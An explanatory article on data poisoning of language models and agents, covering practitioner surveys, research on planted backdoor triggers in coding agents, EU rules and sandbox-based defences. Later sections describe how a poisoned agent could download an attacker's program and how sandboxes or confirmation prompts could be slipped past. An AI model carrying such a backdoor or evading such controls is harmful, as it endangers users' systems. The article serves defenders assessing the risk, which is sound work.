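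Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 86% of the managers felt prepared for data poisoning. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 interviews, in which one of 21 practitioners had deployed any defence. The managers also named misinformation (42%) and AI-generated phishing (38%) as the biggest emerging threats of the coming year, followed by employees' unapproved use of AI and deepfakes in virtual meetings. Poisoning is not on that list, although a quarter of the managers said their organisation had already experienced it.

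In a 2026 survey for Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, security staff selected their main concerns about AI in their own systems:

| Concern | Share selecting it |
|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive data | 61% |
| Violations of data security and privacy | 56% |
| Misuse of AI tools | 51% |
| Software vulnerabilities in AI tools | 49% |
| Unauthorised access to AI tools | 39% |
| Model integrity, including poisoning | 34% |
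| Supply-chain risks in AI components | 23% |
| Unapproved use of AI by employees | 19% |

Darktrace, which sells security products, also counts attacks on finished models in its integrity category, so fewer than 34% of respondents may have meant poisoning. Still, its ranking agrees with the older surveys. Practitioners take the possibility of poisoning seriously but rank leaks and ordinary misuse above it.

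Surveys of this kind cannot measure poisoning of the models most people use. Only a few companies pretrain large models, and a sample of several thousand security managers may include almost none of their staff. The other respondents cannot see the training data, so they would have to notice a planted behaviour in the model itself, and if the interviews are typical, they are not looking for one. Respondents can therefore miss real poisoning or report poisoning that did not happen, and nobody knows which error is larger.

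### The case for putting other defences first

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include security staff from Meta and Norton, argue that firms have good reason to rank attacks on machine learning low. They say, citing evidence from real systems, that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which rarely requires knowing how a model learns.

Researchers asked a security company for the pages that had confused its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that an attacker might have altered on purpose. The tricks included blurring a logo (23 pages), cropping it (20), altering the style of the company's name (25) and leaving the name out (16). Phishers have used similar tricks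 for decades, and none of those the researchers found looked like the mathematically optimised changes common in research papers.

Their account of Facebook's spam defences explains why fooling one model may achieve little. A spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, before a classifier examines the picture or text being posted. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught him. By the same logic, someone who poisoned the content classifier would still have to get past the other checks.

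The researchers also analysed a competition in which entrants modified ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners sent the detectors only 320 queries, compared with 608 for the team in third place, so their attack was more efficient by the measure researchers often use. But it took two experts 42 days, while one person finished the third-place attack in 12. A criminal who pays for labour would therefore prefer the third-place attack. Cost estimates for poisoning can be too low for the same reason, because the price of domains or comments doesn't include the months of work needed to design poison that survives training.

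Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asking why he should prioritise adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a finished model) when many more common attacks already get past detection. Berlin had clearly considered the threat and decided not to prioritise it, unlike most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed. Companies may spend little on defences because they made the same decision or because they never considered the threat, so low spending is poor evidence that poisoning is harmless.

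All of these cases concern attacks on finished models. Apruzzese and colleagues searched an incident database of more than 1,600 reports for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" and found only eight matches, but they didn't report a search for poisoning. Their conclusion therefore applies to poisoning only by analogy. The analogy is good for marketers and ordinary criminals, who have the simple alternatives described earlier. It is weaker for an intelligence service that can't get its target's AI agent to read its text, because that attacker has no simple alternative comparable to blurring a logo.

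They also don't say that researchers should stop studying unlikely attacks. Their rule is to weigh an attack's likelihood, the damage it would do and the cost of defending against it. A firm can therefore reasonably ignore a frightening attack if it is improbable and the defence is expensive, but should revise that decision when any of these estimates changes.

### What agents and cheap web poisoning changed

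Two of those estimates have changed since December 2022. Research on lapsed domains and planted comments has shown that outsiders can gain access to training data cheaply. The possible damage has also grown, because a coding agent that fails may run an attacker's program on the user's computer, whereas a phishing detector that fails lets someone see a fake login page.

Hu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that an agent's security model should cover where its pretraining data came from. A security model sets out which parts of a system its owner trusts and which parts an attacker might control. A company deploying an agent would normally distrust the web pages the agent reads but trust the model itself. Hu and colleagues object that the model learned from the same untrusted web, and that clean post-training did not remove what they had planted. If they are right, a developer can't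 vouch for an agent on the basis of the last stages of its training alone.

The experiments support the point about post-training, but they didn't test whether outsiders can plant enough text. On that question, Hu and colleagues rely on earlier work on lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots. That work didn't involve placing anything close to the half a million documents used in their main experiments.

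Their recommendations are surprisingly close to the other side's. They doubt that filters can catch enough of the poisoned data, and they point out that removing a harmless-looking file path from a user's request would make the agent less useful. Since nobody can guarantee clean data, they call monitoring the agent's actions "the more practical defense". Berlin could approve spending on monitoring without believing that poisoning is common.

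### Access as the main limit

Anthropic took a position between these two when it published the 250-document result in 2025. It said poisoning might be more practical than people believed, and called on defenders to prepare for attacks that need only a small, fixed number of documents. But it expected the finding to be of limited use to attackers, because they would still need access to the training data. It argued that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

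That example is too simple. Poisoned examples were less effective when packed together in training, so one enormous page might not work as well as 250 separate ones. Filters may also reject the page for its length or repetition. The general point still holds, because the choice of filter alone can greatly change how many posts an attacker needs.

If attackers are limited mainly by access to training data, a developer's decisions about which data to use matter more than new laboratory results. Poisoning becomes easier when a company starts training on a forum anyone can join, and harder when it drops pages with anonymous comments. Outsiders rarely learn about these decisions, which is one reason people with the same published evidence can rank the threat so differently.

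Anthropic has a stake in this dispute because it sells models and agents. Hu and all of Hu's co-authors worked there or in its fellowship programme. The camps also overlap more than their conclusions suggest, since several of the researchers who showed that poisoning is possible wrote in the same papers about how difficult a useful attack would be.

### What a listing or a legal duty means

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's aims and by what the attacker can control. NIST includes poisoning because researchers have shown that it can work. A firm can use the entry to check whether it has overlooked a weakness, but not to learn how often attacks happen.

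The same caution applies to other official and industry lists. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a data-security sheet with partner agencies in 2025, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, maintains a list of risks for applications built on language models. Both cover poisoning, which is a reason to plan for it but not evidence of how often it happens. Nobody has reliable records of that frequency.

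The European Union has gone further by legally requiring high-risk AI systems to be secure. Article 15 of its AI Act lists poisoning among the attacks that providers must address "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider those two words crucial because access to data varies between systems. A provider that gets all its training data from its own sensors could argue that it needs less protection than one that collects web pages.

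The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Many ordinary chatbots and coding agents don't count as high-risk, so the duty won't cover them.

The law could still have an effect beyond the systems it covers. Grosse and colleagues found no sign that practitioners who knew more about security restricted access to their data or models more than others did, and they infer that safer systems will need regulation. Mink and colleagues' participants studied whatever clients and compliance rules demanded. Once buyers have to show that they considered poisoning, they will probably ask their suppliers about it, and the suppliers' engineers will have a reason to learn the answer.

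### Priorities for three kinds of organisation

How high a firm ranks poisoning should depend on which parts of the process it controls. The table gives a judgement based on the evidence so far, not an official standard.

| Organisation | What it controls | Priority of poisoning | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory, which pretrains large models | Crawls, filters, every training stage and release tests | High, because one fault reaches every customer | Limit what anonymous writers can contribute, and test how much poison survives training |
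| Firm that fine-tunes a model on its own data | A small dataset and the choice of base model | Moderate, and higher if outsiders supply examples | Record who wrote or changed each example, and compare each new model with the last |
| Firm that only buys a model | What the model may read, run and change | Low as a separate project | Restrict permissions and check actions |

**A frontier laboratory** is the only one of the three that can examine the pretraining data or repeat the experiments at full scale. It also has the most to lose, since it may have to retrain a model and explain the fault to everyone who built a product on it. Even if successful attacks are very rare, it makes sense for a few laboratories to spend money on the problem on behalf of millions of users who can't. The laboratories also employ the people with the most access, so they need to watch for insiders as well as planted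 web pages.

**A firm that fine-tunes** has a much smaller dataset, and Souly and colleagues found that fewer than 100 poisoned examples can be enough. Suppose a retailer trains an assistant on 10,000 customer-support conversations. One persistent customer could account for 60 of them. But the model learns to imitate the replies, and the customer writes only the questions, so he would have to trick the staff into giving the answers he wants. A contractor who writes replies controls both the trigger and the response. The retailer should therefore worry more about the contractor, as the sabotaged labels in the 2022 survey suggest.

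Poisoning becomes a higher priority if the firm retrains automatically on users' ratings, which puts it in a position like Gmail's. The firm also has to trust the maker of the base model. It can check that the file it downloaded matches the one the maker published, but this doesn't reveal a fault already in the published file.

A firm that only buys a model can't inspect the data or the training, and testing has almost no chance of finding an unknown trigger. The firm can require the supplier by contract to report any known fault. It can also ask where the data came from and how it was screened, but the answers are hard to verify. The firm has far more control over what happens after the model produces an output.

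### Why limited permissions help whatever the cause

Hu and colleagues recommend running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or network. They also recommend least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its current task requires. To check actions before they run, they suggest classifiers and lists of permitted commands.

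If a backdoored agent tries to download the attacker's program, a sandbox that allows connections only to a few approved sites will block the download. If the program does arrive, it can't read passwords that were never inside the sandbox or change files that the agent may only read. These restrictions work even if no one knows that a trigger exists.

Because the same controls also work against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, the buyer can count all three benefits. The yearly value of a control, before its cost, is roughly:

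value = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) × loss × share of incidents stopped

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the yearly chances of a harmful command caused by poisoning, prompt injection and ordinary error. Suppose they are 0.1%, 5% and 5%, an incident costs $200,000 and the sandbox stops 80% of incidents, whatever their cause. All of these numbers are invented:

(0.001 + 0.05 + 0.05) × $200,000 × 0.8 = $16,160

A sandbox that costs $10,000 a year is worth buying, but poisoning accounts for only $160 of its value. A product that stopped 80% of poisoning incidents and nothing else would be worth buying only if it cost less than $160. If the buyer has underestimated poisoning tenfold, the sandbox is worth $17,600 and is still worth buying, so the buyer can decide without settling the dispute between the two camps.

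These controls can fail against poisoning. An attacker might host his program on a site the firm has approved, such as a popular code repository. If an agent asks for human confirmation a hundred times a day, people stop reading the requests. Confirmation may also work badly against the most successful trigger in the experiments, which was tested on requests to set something up. A user who has just asked an agent to install a tool expects it to download a script and will probably approve it.

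A sandbox also limits only what the agent does inside it. If a poisoned model writes code with a subtle security flaw, the code may work normally in the sandbox and cause harm months later, after the firm has released it to customers. Code review and security testing can catch such flaws, and they also catch mistakes unrelated to poisoning. A sandbox doesn't help against a chatbot that favours one brand or government, because the chatbot runs no commands. Its users would have to compare its answers with other sources.
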